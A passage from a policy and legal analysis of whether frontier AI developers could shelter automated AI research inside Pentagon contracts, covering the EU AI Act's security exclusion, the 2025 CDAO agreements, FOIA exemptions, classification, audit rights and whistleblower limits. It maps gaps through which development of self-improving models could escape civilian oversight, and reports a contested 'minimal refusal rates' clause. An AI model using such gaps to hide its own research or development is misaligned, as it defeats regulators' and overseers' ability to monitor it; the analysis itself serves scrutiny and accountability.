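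It might instead sell a distilled model, which is a smaller model trained on the outputs of a larger "parent". The Commission lets a company leave the parent's training out of the distilled model's computing total, but the company must still count the computing that generated the private training data. The total for the European version could then fall below 10²⁵, and the presumption of systemic risk would not apply. But the Commission can designate a smaller model if its capabilities warrant it. It might also decide that the distilled version is the same model as its parent, since it lists distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary between models.

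The full claim is strongest when the company brings back only an idea. If the secret program finds a more efficient way to train models, the company can use it on a new commercial model. The new model has to meet every duty in the table, but the company does not have to report the secret program as a separate model. The guidelines also do not count computing that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", for example in exploratory research. That wording fits poorly when AI agents run the experiments and apply the lessons themselves, so the computing used for automated research might count even though computing used for the same work by people would not. For a model already far above the threshold, counting it would change little except the figure in the notification.

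### Private companies and national security in EU case law

The strongest legal argument against a wide exclusion comes from *Privacy International*, a judgment of October 2020. A British law from 1984 let the government order telecommunications companies to give the intelligence agencies data about customers' communications and locations. The Court of Justice of the EU held that such a law fell under the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications, because its national security purpose alone did not take the companies' handling of data out of EU law.

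The Advocate General, who advises the court, had reached the same view, writing that requiring private parties to cooperate brings the activity "into an area governed by EU law" (quoted in ITPro, *‘National security’ can’t be used as an excuse to bypass privacy laws*). In *La Quadrature du Net*, decided on the same day as *Privacy International*, the court confirmed that the security exception covered only what governments do without involving private companies. *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* (Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou, 2025) finds that the boundary remains uncertain.

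The exclusion in Article 2(3) of the AI Act does not distinguish between governments and companies. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), by the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, argues that this may contradict the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, which ranks above the act. A future ruling could therefore narrow the exclusion.

The parallel with *Privacy International* is incomplete, though. The court was interpreting a directive that already regulated telecommunications companies, and it stopped a member state from using national security to escape that directive. In the AI Act, EU legislators themselves decided to leave private contractors out, and the 2020 judgments don't clearly require them to regulate every company that does security work. A court seems more likely to interpret Article 2(3) narrowly than to strike it down. For instance, it could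 limit the exclusion to systems that serve military or security purposes "exclusively", or hold that the exclusion doesn't cover AI models.

The British companies were also ordered to hand over data from their civilian business, whereas a developer chooses to sign a defense contract and may build something that no civilian ever uses. The two situations are most alike when the military work relies on the company's ordinary products or its customers' data. EU data protection law can then apply even if the AI Act does not. The treaty provision behind these cases protects only the member states' responsibility for their own security, so the Pentagon could not invoke it.

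### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, a state need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". "Related to" is much broader than the AI Act's "exclusively", and a project with both civilian and security aims could qualify. The convention also refers to activities throughout an AI system's lifecycle, which covers training and research more plainly than the AI Act's terms about the sale, supply and use of systems.

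The convention is stricter in other respects. Its security exemption is optional, so a state may still apply the treaty to security work. The exemption is also granted on the understanding that such work respects international law, including human rights. According to Verfassungsblog, the explanatory report lists the European Convention on Human Rights among the obligations that continue to bind states. Article 2(3) of the AI Act contains no similar condition. However, the convention does not cover national defense, so a state could leave a defense contract for automated AI research unregulated without breaching the treaty. The convention binds governments, and a developer would have duties only under the laws those governments pass.

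### Critics and defenders

Critics of the AI Act's exclusion mostly worry about technology that moves from military to civilian use. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that checking a system only when it reaches the civilian market is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how its makers collected the data or trained the model. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organization PAX adds that a system trained on classified or biased military data may not meet civilian standards. The Commission's view that a general-purpose model's life starts at pre-training partly addresses Ajanovic's concern, but a company cannot go back and run a risk assessment at an earlier stage of development.

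Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disputes the claim that military AI is ungoverned. He points to procurement and certification standards that are mandatory in practice, and to the rule that even brief civilian use brings a system under the act. But those standards test whether equipment works safely for the armed forces, and were not written to control automated AI research. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) had earlier defended the exclusion on the grounds that autonomous weapons need international rules, not regional ones. That is a good reason to leave weapons out of the act, but a weaker one for leaving out a general-purpose model that an army pays for.

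Besliu also describes two projects that the European Defence Fund supports: FaRADAI, an €18 million project on AI for military settings where data is scarce, and EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million system for handling cyber incidents on military networks. Both projects include companies that also develop technology with civilian uses. Two of these companies, Hensoldt and Indra, have not explained what stops knowledge and tools from passing between their military and civilian work. No EU institution tracks the systems after the projects end. Besliu reports no transfer that broke the rules, and neither company is a frontier AI developer.

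Cost may restrain companies more than supervision does. Vogiatzoglou expects that a separate system built only for national security, to avoid the act, might not be profitable. A frontier developer can build a separate system cheaply if it runs on the same model as the commercial product, but a separate model requires paying for another large training run. If the developer spreads that cost by selling one model to both military and civilian customers, the model falls under the act as soon as the developer sells it in Europe.

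## The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI developers

In June and July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to build prototypes for the military. According to their public text, the agreements pay the companies to adapt AI to military tasks, which includes some work on the models themselves. The published text does not mention AI systems that do AI research or the training of a successor model, either to fund or to forbid such work.

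### How the companies came to defense work

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" applications. The company then deleted that phrase but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. Meta had a similar rule for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, and on November 4, 2024 it made an exception for US agencies and contractors working on defense.

Three days later, Anthropic announced that it would supply its Claude models to US defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir, a data analytics company approved for classified work. The models would run on Amazon's cloud. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) attributes the Pentagon's wide use of Anthropic's technology to the Palantir partnership. In December 2024, OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons manufacturer, on defenses against drones. The two companies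 planned to train models on Anduril's records of drone threats, so OpenAI was already willing to do some military development, though for a narrow task.

In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. It had made the pledge after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage.

OpenAI, Meta and Google each had a company rule restricting military work, and each changed its rule or made an exception. None of them needed a contract to get around the rule. The rules covered who could use the technology, not how the companies did their research, so they are only loosely comparable to a commitment to slow automated AI research. Still, these cases support the view that a developer would sooner rewrite an inconvenient promise than hide work that breaks it.

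The Pentagon announced OpenAI's agreement on June 16, 2025 and the other three on July 14. OpenAI's models had already reached classified users through Microsoft's cloud. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reports that the Pentagon had approved Microsoft's version for the highest classification level months before the June award.

### What the companies agreed to do

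All four deals are prototype other transaction agreements, which the Pentagon uses to fund research and development on new technologies and prototypes, according to Calibre Defence's *Defence AI*. Federal law gives the Pentagon separate authorities for research projects and prototypes, and CDAO used the one for prototypes. That choice suggests the office wanted products that soldiers and staff could try out. However, the law defines prototype projects broadly enough to include a proof of concept, so a new AI model could probably qualify.

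In its July announcement, CDAO (2025) describes the aim as "agentic AI workflows", in which AI agents carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. The contract documents, which The Intercept obtained through its FOIA lawsuit, give a broader purpose: the prototypes should "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

That covers almost anything the Pentagon does. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects* gives a sense of the likely projects by citing a list that CDAO drew up the year before for a related program. The military uses include planning, logistics, weapons testing and cyber operations, and the office uses include finance, health records, legal work and software development. Software development is the closest to automated AI research because the same coding agents can do both, but an agent that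 writes accounting software for the Pentagon isn't helping its maker train the next model.

In its announcement, OpenAI emphasized the office work, mentioning health care for service members, data on military purchasing, and cyber defense. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the applications were "yet to be determined" and could include all of the company's services. Because the scope is so open, the list of deliverables matters more than the statement of purpose, but the government has blacked out part of that list.

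The agreements also give the Pentagon access to the companies' people and equipment. A CDAO official called access to "top tier talent" critical. Google's award covers its AI chips, its software for coordinating agents and a version of its cloud that runs offline and is cleared for secret data, according to Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet*. A developer that wanted to train a model in secret would need equipment of this kind. Google, however, said it would use the technology to deploy AI agents across the Pentagon's systems.

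OpenAI's agreement originally had an estimated completion date of July 2026. The end date later moved to June 15, 2027, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a database of federal contracts. The other three agreements began with two-year terms. OpenAI's is also meant to lead to a possible production agreement, under which the Pentagon would buy a successful prototype in quantity. Federal law lets the Pentagon award a production agreement without a new competition if it awarded the prototype agreement competitively, as HigherGov records for OpenAI's.

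Which company signed each agreement could matter under California's SB 53, because the law's clause on federal contracts requires the frontier developer itself to be a party. OpenAI's agreement is with OpenAI Public Sector LLC, a subsidiary that sells to governments. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Three companies to develop artificial intelligence (AI) for military command and control* (2025) lists Google Public Sector and AIQ Phase among the July recipients. CDAO's list has xAI in place of AIQ Phase, so xAI apparently signed through that company. A developer whose sales subsidiary signed the contract would have trouble using the clause if it is read literally, though a court might treat the subsidiary and its parent as one business.

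### Briefings in both directions

All four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision. The companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform, how people might use them in future and how the technology is likely to develop. They also comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. In return, the Pentagon can share test datasets, mission briefings and its plans for adopting AI.

Google's own duties include informing the Pentagon about the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries" and teaching seminars on responsible AI. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, in which officials work through a simulated crisis. Some briefings are classified.

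The companies also promised "risk forecasting", which means predicting the dangers of their own future models. According to the contract text, this should help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". A developer that expected its models to start improving themselves quickly would have an obvious reason to include that in its forecast. The Pentagon could then learn privately how much of a company's research is done by AI systems, which the Whitesides bill would let civilian testers ask about. The published wording doesn't require companies to report that figure, so this depends on what they choose to include.

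Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute doubts that such forecasts are worth much. She told The Intercept that the labs' forecasts so far contain little evidence and emphasize risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race with rival countries. If she is right, private briefings to the Pentagon are a poor substitute for an independent check by a civilian body, even when the companies give them in good faith.

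### Does any clause cover research on AI itself?

Two passages come close. The first is the phrase "iterative refinement of frontier AI models", which appears in all four agreements. According to The Intercept, the Pentagon hoped that exchanging information would make this refinement possible, and the same sentence ties it to problems in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Refining a model in this sense most naturally means adjusting it, testing it with military users and adjusting it again. The phrase would have to be read very broadly to cover training the company's next general-purpose model.

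The other passage describes a deliverable, so it creates a firmer duty to work on models. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes an expanded version of OpenAI's agreement that includes the heading "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" and defines mission models as OpenAI models "designed for national security use cases". OpenAI and the Pentagon dispute part of the definition and say the government released a draft by mistake. But the heading also appears in the version OpenAI signed on February 27, 2026, so some task of this kind probably survived the negotiations.

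"Refinement" implies that a model already exists. In June 2025, OpenAI was offering custom models to national security customers on a limited basis, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports on early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models. Both are consistent with training commercial models further for military users. This is a limited form of development, since it changes the model but doesn't produce a successor.

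AI agents may well do some of the work on a Mission Model. OpenAI's research staff hand many of their tasks to coding agents, and nothing in the published text requires them to work differently on this project. This is an inference from how the company works, since no public document describes the project's staffing. If the staff use agents to prepare training data, run tests and fix code, the Pentagon is already paying for AI research done partly by AI. That would be routine use of the company's tools, far more limited than a program in which agents design and train the next frontier model.

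No published clause forbids such a program either. OpenAI says its agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. These restrictions cover what the military does with the technology and don't limit how OpenAI builds it.

A contract that merely doesn't prohibit research gives a developer little help against a civilian limit on it. A company doesn't need the Pentagon's permission for research that is already lawful, and it can't cite a contract as a reason to ignore a civilian rule unless the contract calls for the work or requires secrecy about it. A developer could act on the published passages on refining models and still meet every reporting duty in SB 53.

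The agreements are also a poor fit for the EU's exclusion for purely military systems, because CDAO follows a "commercial-first" policy of starting from products already on the market.

### The parts that the government blacked out

This reading rests on incomplete documents. The Intercept received more than 400 pages, but the government withheld descriptions of the deliverables it added as the project grew, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. In OpenAI's February 27 version, which covers classified networks, the government blacked out everything under the heading on Mission Models and a whole section called "System Oversight". The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but as of September 2026 the government had not released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

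From the heading alone, readers can't tell whether the hidden text on Mission Models describes a few weeks of fine-tuning or a new model trained from scratch. They also can't tell whether it specifies who may see the results, which would affect whether OpenAI can use them elsewhere.

A blacked-out page is weak evidence of secret AI research, because governments routinely withhold prices, network details and descriptions of military problems. The lack of public evidence for such research is also weak evidence that none exists. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues in *Business of Military AI* that minimal transparency has shielded the military's use of AI from meaningful scrutiny by the public and legislators. If an added deliverable did call for automated AI research, its description would be among the passages the government has withheld.

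### A ceiling of $200 million and an obligation of $2 million

News reports usually gave the value of each agreement as $200 million. That figure is a ceiling, the most the Pentagon can spend without changing the agreement, and it could spend far less. When the Pentagon made the award to OpenAI, it obligated $1,999,998, meaning it legally committed to pay that sum from money Congress had provided. This was about 1 percent of the ceiling. CDAO's July announcement gives only the ceilings for the other three companies.

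The day after the OpenAI award, Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* contrasted it with Pentagon technology contracts that have huge advertised totals, run for many years and guarantee only a small part of the money. That contrast has since weakened, because OpenAI's agreement now runs for two years and the amount in the HigherGov entry had risen by just one dollar, to $1,999,999, by March 31, 2026.

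The database's account of the spending is incomplete. It lists the award's maximum value as $1,999,999 and omits the $200 million ceiling. It also places the work in Las Vegas, although most of it would take place in and around Washington, according to the Pentagon's notice. Payments for classified work might not appear at all.

Other publicly known contract amounts are small too. In October 2025, US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, signed a separate $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI and obligated the full amount. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, calls this the company's largest public payout from the federal government. HigherGov lists the project as "AI Platform Training". This more likely means teaching Cyber Command's staff to use OpenAI's software than training a model, because the purchase has a federal product code for education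 and training.

The first $2 million for OpenAI came from the Pentagon's budget for research, development, test and evaluation. That budget also pays for building and testing prototypes of every kind, so the money didn't necessarily fund AI research. Agencies use the award's product code, DA10, for business software they buy as an online service.

Two million dollars would pay for little frontier research, and even the contract's full ceiling equaled only 2 percent of the annual revenue that OpenAI claimed at the time. A secret program to build a successor model would need much more money, from either a classified budget or the company.

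No public record shows that OpenAI has put its own money into such a program under the contract. A prototype agreement normally requires either a substantial role for a company new to traditional defense contracting or a private contribution to the cost. OpenAI's agreement relies on its status as a newcomer, and HigherGov reports no funding from outside the government. If OpenAI did spend its own money on related research, it would not necessarily have to report it as part of the agreement.

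### Who would own the results

Even if the work produced something valuable, such as a better model or a cheaper way to train one, the full claim also requires that the developer can use it in commercial products. The Intercept's articles quote no clause on ownership from any of the four agreements, and the Pentagon's standard clauses don't apply automatically to other transaction agreements. The two sides negotiate these rights, often starting from the standard clauses.

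Under those clauses, the contractor normally keeps ownership of the software and technical data it produces, and the government receives a license. How much the license allows depends on who paid:

- If the government paid for all of the development, it gets unlimited rights and can share the result with anyone, including the contractor's competitors.
- If both sides paid, the government can use the result for its own purposes and share it with other contractors who work for it. After a set period, usually five years, its rights become unlimited.
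- If the company paid for everything, the government gets much narrower rights. For commercial software, it generally accepts the license that other customers get.

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets contractors keep the rights to inventions they make with federal money and gives the government a free license to use them. That act doesn't cover other transaction agreements either, so the parties can agree on different patent terms.

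These rules don't suit AI models well. A Mission Model would probably combine a commercial model, which the company trained at great expense to itself, with a small amount of further training that the Pentagon paid for. The standard clauses are meant to separate privately funded parts from publicly funded ones. This is possible if the military training produces an add-on file for the original model. If the training instead changes numbers throughout the model, nobody can separate out the part that the Pentagon paid for.

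The Pentagon and the developers have argued over the ownership and permitted uses of AI systems since the awards. In August 2025, a month after signing the last of the agreements, the Pentagon published a guide to intellectual property in AI programs. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) calls the department's approach "conflicted" and describes growing tension with AI developers over these issues in the last quarter of 2025.

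Applied to the full claim, the ordinary rules would lead to roughly these outcomes:

| Result of the work | Rights under the ordinary rules | Main obstacle to commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| The company's existing model | The company owns it and the Pentagon has a license | None |
| A version trained further with Pentagon money | The company owns it and the Pentagon has broad rights to use it | Classified or restricted data used in the training |
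| A better training method | The company can use and patent it, and the Pentagon has a license | Classification, or a secrecy order on the patent application |
| A successor model that the Pentagon paid for in full | The company owns it, but the Pentagon can share it with competitors | Loss of exclusivity, as well as any classification |

In most cases, ownership would not stop a company from using the results, but it would give the company a good reason to avoid Pentagon funding for its most important research. No frontier developer wants the government to have the right to pass its next model to a competitor. A company could protect itself by funding the research itself, but research that the Pentagon neither ordered nor paid for is harder to present as contract work. Since the terms are negotiable, a developer with enough bargaining power might persuade the Pentagon to order the research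 and still accept narrow rights to the results.

Secrecy would be the larger obstacle. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, the US government can classify information that it owns or controls, or that someone produces for it, which could include a training method discovered under a Pentagon contract. The order prohibits classifying basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security, and this might protect a method that works equally well for any model. But officials decide what is related to national security, and they could easily argue that a technique that makes frontier models much stronger is. Under the Invention Secrecy Act, the government can also block a patent application and keep the invention secret, even when a company paid for the work itself.

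In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to write contracts that bar vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without explicit consent. That instruction probably doesn't govern the CDAO agreements, because it exempts national security systems and covers only purchases that agencies began in the autumn of 2025 or later. The Pentagon would have needed to negotiate a similar rule to restrict training on military data.

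General experience is much harder to control. The military briefings are meant to inform what the companies develop, so some knowledge should pass into commercial work. An engineer who learns on a military project that a certain mix of training data works better can apply that lesson to the next commercial model, unless the finding is classified or the contract restricts its use.

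## The lawsuit over the contracts and what the public can learn

Most of what the public knows about the wording of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements comes from the FOIA lawsuit that The Intercept brought with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. In 2026 the suit produced more than 400 pages of agreements and amendments, many of them heavily blacked out.

The Intercept (2026) reported in March that neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon would release their new agreement for classified networks, and that OpenAI had published only snippets of it. OpenAI chose the snippets itself, so readers couldn't tell whether the text it left out qualified them.

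The full claim fails if a civilian regulator can learn about the research without a report from the company, for instance through court-ordered disclosure, spending records or someone with inside access.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

One of the released documents, amendment P00003, defined OpenAI's Mission Models as models for national security uses that have "minimal refusal rates". AI models refuse some requests, usually on safety grounds. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT refused to rank targets for drone strikes when The Intercept asked it to.

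When The Intercept asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, a Justice Department attorney representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the attorney said to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested that the document might be a draft, but he wasn't sure what it was or why the department had released it. He promised a full account, then stopped replying. Days later the attorney said that the document was not the final version and that the "correct document" would follow, without giving a date. It had not arrived when The Intercept published its article in September 2026, and the matter seems not to have been publicly resolved since.

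OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase, the company rejected it, and the signed agreement doesn't include it. This fits OpenAI's public position on its February agreement, which is that it is unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work.

There is also evidence against OpenAI's account. The FOIA request covered only final, executed documents and explicitly excluded drafts, and nothing in the released papers is marked as a draft. A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003 that day. But it doesn't prove which text they agreed to, since they could have used the same number for the draft and the final version.

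The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's. OpenAI says it never agreed to such language, while the Pentagon's spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with the company. The spokesman's statement would be true even if the phrase had been in P00003 and a later amendment had replaced it. The final text of P00003 would settle the matter, provided the government didn't black out the definition.

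The Intercept discloses that it has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024, which is a reason to read its account with some care. However, neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon claims the document is forged. They dispute only whether it was the version they signed.

Even if the clause were in force, it would not show that the Pentagon was paying for automated AI research, because a low refusal rate affects how a model responds to its users. The episode is more useful as evidence about FOIA, since the government's lawyer could not reliably say which contract was in force and an outsider could not check. If OpenAI is right, the public learned of the Pentagon's request only because someone released the wrong file.

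### What FOIA allows the government to withhold

The Department of War says it strives to maintain a "presumption of openness" in its FOIA work. The law starts from that presumption, but several of its exemptions closely fit defense AI projects.

The first exemption protects properly classified information. Judges can review whether the government classified a document properly, but they usually defer to the executive branch on national security. If a program's existence is secret, the agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has records. A request about automated AI research in a classified program could therefore get the same answer whether or not the program existed.

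The fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court made it easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which ended the requirement that a company show disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. It is now enough that the company normally keeps the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Frontier developers already keep their training methods private, so they could easily meet this test for anything they tell the Pentagon about AI research.

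For other transaction agreements, Section 4021(i) of Title 10 of the U.S. Code also exempts certain material from FOIA for five years after the Pentagon receives it. The exemption covers proposals and their supporting documents, as well as business plans and technical information that a company submits in confidence while seeking an agreement. If a developer had proposed research on self-improving models in the spring of 2025, the proposal would be exempt until the spring of 2030, and other exemptions might still apply after that. The signed agreement is not covered, so the government can withhold parts of it only under FOIA's general exemptions, which is why The Intercept could obtain the contracts.

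FOIA also covers only records that an agency has obtained or controls. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that data produced and kept by a federally funded research group were not agency records. If a developer's agents trained a successor model on the company's own computers, FOIA probably wouldn't cover the code and experiment logs until the Pentagon acquired copies. This gap may matter more than any of the exemptions, because the company would hold most of the evidence of automated AI research.

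Other requesters have had similar trouble. The Air Force Research Laboratory paid a generative AI company more than $100,000, and when a news site asked for records of the contract, the laboratory sent page after page that was completely blacked out, according to 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test*. The ACLU sued the National Security Agency, the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for records on the NSA's use of AI (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief*, 2024). More than a year later, in June 2025, the parties to two lawsuits about AI at the Pentagon and the NSA were still negotiating requests or waiting for documents, according to Mealey's *Parties* (2025). Commercial models can go through several generations in that time, so even a successful suit may produce records of research that ended long ago.

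### Spending records

People can look up most federal contracts on USAspending.gov, the government's public spending site. According to Poulson, other transaction agreements don't appear there because they fall outside the ordinary purchasing regulations.

In 2021, Congress told the Pentagon to collect information on individual other transaction agreements in a public, searchable database. The provision, printed in the notes to Section 4021 in the U.S. Code, lets the secretary of defense leave out an agreement if disclosing it would be inappropriate on national security grounds. It doesn't require the department to publish a list of what it has left out.

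The main public source for these agreements was an older database, the Federal Procurement Data System. The government has been phasing out anonymous access to it, and in late February 2026 its website began redirecting visitors to SAM.gov, which requires an account to see the records and limits automated searches more tightly. OpenAI's $3.5 million deal with Cyber Command went almost unnoticed for months, which Poulson blames on the poor public reporting of these agreements. He still found the record, so the change makes research harder but not impossible.

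The official data can also be wrong. Ronald Lovelace, a cybersecurity researcher, inserted two fictitious $1 subawards to OpenAI to demonstrate a weakness in the system. He says he reported them to the responsible inspector general in mid-2025, but they were still in the government's databases when Poulson wrote about them in 2026.

Press accounts disagree about what kind of deals the 2025 agreements are. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* calls them indefinite-delivery contracts, under which an agency orders work as it needs it. Maginative calls them other transaction agreements, as the official records do. A Pentagon official would not tell DefenseScoop whether CDAO had made any awards under the deals or how it had checked that the four companies' models were safe. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's earlier AI center,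 said he used to withhold sensitive details but felt he owed the public an explanation of how his office tested AI.

Even a perfect database of contracts would reveal little about the research. The entries record the parties, dates, amounts and perhaps a short description, but they wouldn't show whether engineers or AI agents did the work.

### What companies and their staff may disclose

A contract can also stop a company from discussing work that isn't classified. The Pentagon's standard clause on this, DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), forbids a contractor to release any unclassified information about the contract or a related program to anyone outside its organization. It exempts information that is already public, releases that the contracting officer approves in writing, and projects that the officer has formally determined to be fundamental research.

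Like the Pentagon's other standard clauses, this one binds the AI developers only if their agreements include it, and the published text doesn't show that they do. If they do, "anyone" would include a state agency, and the company would need the officer's approval before sending California a report about the program. SB 53's clause on federal contracts would then matter only if the officer refused.

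Employees can see classified information only if they have a security clearance and need that information for their work. They sign a nondisclosure agreement that still binds them after they leave, and they can be prosecuted for revealing secrets. The company's safety staff may not know about a project unless the Pentagon has cleared them for it. OpenAI says its arrangement for classified networks keeps cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop", so some specialists outside the sales and engineering teams should know how the military uses its models, but they can't discuss classified details with colleagues who lack clearance.

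### Tradewinds and the $500 million threshold

Companies can also reach military buyers through Tradewinds, a marketplace that CDAO runs. According to the news site Infobae's summary of an investigation by the magazine Wired, a company uploads a video of up to five minutes about how its product would meet one of the Pentagon's stated needs. A panel reviews the videos at least once a month. Once the panel accepts a product, officials can buy it without holding another competition, because the review counts as one.

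An official told Wired that some awards took less than a week. The program's average was 51 days in fiscal 2024, when buyers made $200 million in awards through the marketplace, according to Tradewinds (2024). The total had passed $3.26 billion by February 2026, according to Infobae, which cites the newsletter AI Weekly.

Only people with .gov or .mil email addresses can enter the marketplace, which shuts out journalists and most researchers but might admit congressional staff and even state regulators. Those who get in would find short product pitches but no contracts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all appear as participants, but none has confirmed using Tradewinds to get its current agreement. The priorities that Infobae lists for 2026 include making forces more lethal and using AI agents to help select targets, but not research on AI itself.

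Infobae adds that the Pentagon can spend up to $500 million on a single other transaction agreement without notifying Congress. This is correct for prototypes, but the threshold is lower for follow-on production. Section 4022 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, sets both thresholds.

| Expected cost to the Pentagon | Special approval | Notice to Congress |
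|---|---|---|
| Prototype, up to $100 million | None | None |
| Prototype, above $100 million and up to $500 million | The head of the contracting office must find in writing that this type of agreement is essential to the project's success | None |
| Prototype, above $500 million | The agency's top purchasing official must find in writing that it is essential to critical national security objectives | At least 30 days in advance |
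| Follow-on production, above $100 million | One of a small group of senior officials must make a similar finding | When the official uses the authority |

PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, an unofficial copy of the law from September 2026, contains the same amounts. The threshold for advance notice applies to each agreement separately. Each of the 2025 agreements has a ceiling of $200 million, so none required advance notice, although together they could cost $800 million. If the Pentagon follows OpenAI's prototype with a production agreement worth more than $100 million, it will have to tell the defense committees.

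The thresholds count only what the Pentagon expects to pay. If a developer spent $2 billion of its own money on research under a $50 million prototype agreement, Section 4022 would not require the Pentagon to notify Congress.

### Who can still see the work

All of this supports the claim that the public can see very little of what happens under these agreements, but not the stronger claim that nobody outside the program can see it.

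Congress has the broadest access. The Pentagon must report each year to the armed services and appropriations committees on its use of other transaction agreements and the money involved. Until 2023, another law required an annual report with the purpose, description and status of prototype projects, which would have been more useful for spotting unusual AI research. The Pentagon must normally notify the defense committees 30 days before it starts a special access program, which has tighter secrecy than ordinary classified work. The secretary of defense can waive the regular reports on such a program, but must still inform the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. Intelligence agencies must separately keep the intelligence committees informed.

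These committees depend largely on what the Pentagon chooses to tell them. The reporting laws don't require the Pentagon to say how much of the research AI systems do, so an accurate report could list a project as a software prototype and never mention that agents were designing its successor. A committee that discovered this could question officials, cut the program's funding or change the law. But it couldn't enforce SB 53 or the EU AI Act, or pass classified findings to the regulators who do.

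The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, can seek records directly from the company. Under Section 4022 of the U.S. Code, a prototype agreement providing for more than $5 million in payments must normally give GAO the right to examine any participant's records. The ceilings on the 2025 agreements far exceed that amount, but the $3.5 million Cyber Command deal falls below it.

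GAO's right to see records has limits. It doesn't apply to a company that in the previous year signed no other agreement allowing government audits, which might exempt newcomers to defense work. If a company's only government agreements that year were cooperative agreements or other transactions, GAO can see only the types of records that those agreements opened to auditors. The Pentagon can also waive the requirement in the public interest, but must first give Congress and GAO its reasons. GAO's access ends three years after the final payment.

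The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate waste, fraud and abuse inside the department, including in classified programs. The secretary of defense may block an inquiry into intelligence or other sensitive matters, but must explain the decision to Congress. The inspector general's office is also vulnerable to political pressure. In January 2025, President Donald Trump dismissed the inspector general along with more than a dozen counterparts at other agencies.

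Even the Pentagon may not see much of a company's research. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that the government could do much more with a model's weights than with access alone. Anthropic told the outlet that it does not share its weights. Unless the agreement called for more, the Pentagon's testers could examine how a finished model behaved without learning whether people or AI agents had trained it. An inspector general or committee that relied on the Pentagon's files would lack the same information. The Pentagon has also recently cut its independent testing office by half, according to Heidy Khlaaf.

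Employees of the developer would know much more. Federal law protects defense contractors' staff who report wrongdoing to members of Congress, inspectors general, GAO or certain other officials. Counsel Stack, a legal database, lists a standard defense clause requiring companies to tell workers about their rights. But the law refers to employees of contractors and grantees, and Section 4021 describes other transactions as distinct from contracts and grants. Staff working only under such an agreement may therefore lack this protection unless the agreement itself grants it. Separate, more limited rules apply to intelligence work, and a cleared employee may give classified information only to someone authorized to receive it.

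The protection is also limited to reports of violations of law related to the contract, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. If a national security exemption made the research lawful, the employee could not report it as a breach of the civilian limit. They would have to reasonably believe that the work was dangerous or badly managed, which is harder to show when the concern is what a future model might do.

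## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the classified-network agreements of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to lift two limits on how the US military could use its Claude models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. On the day Anthropic's deadline expired, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The dispute was about uses of finished models, not research, but it is the best public evidence of how effective a developer's own rule is when the Pentagon objects to it.

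### From the first demand to the deadline

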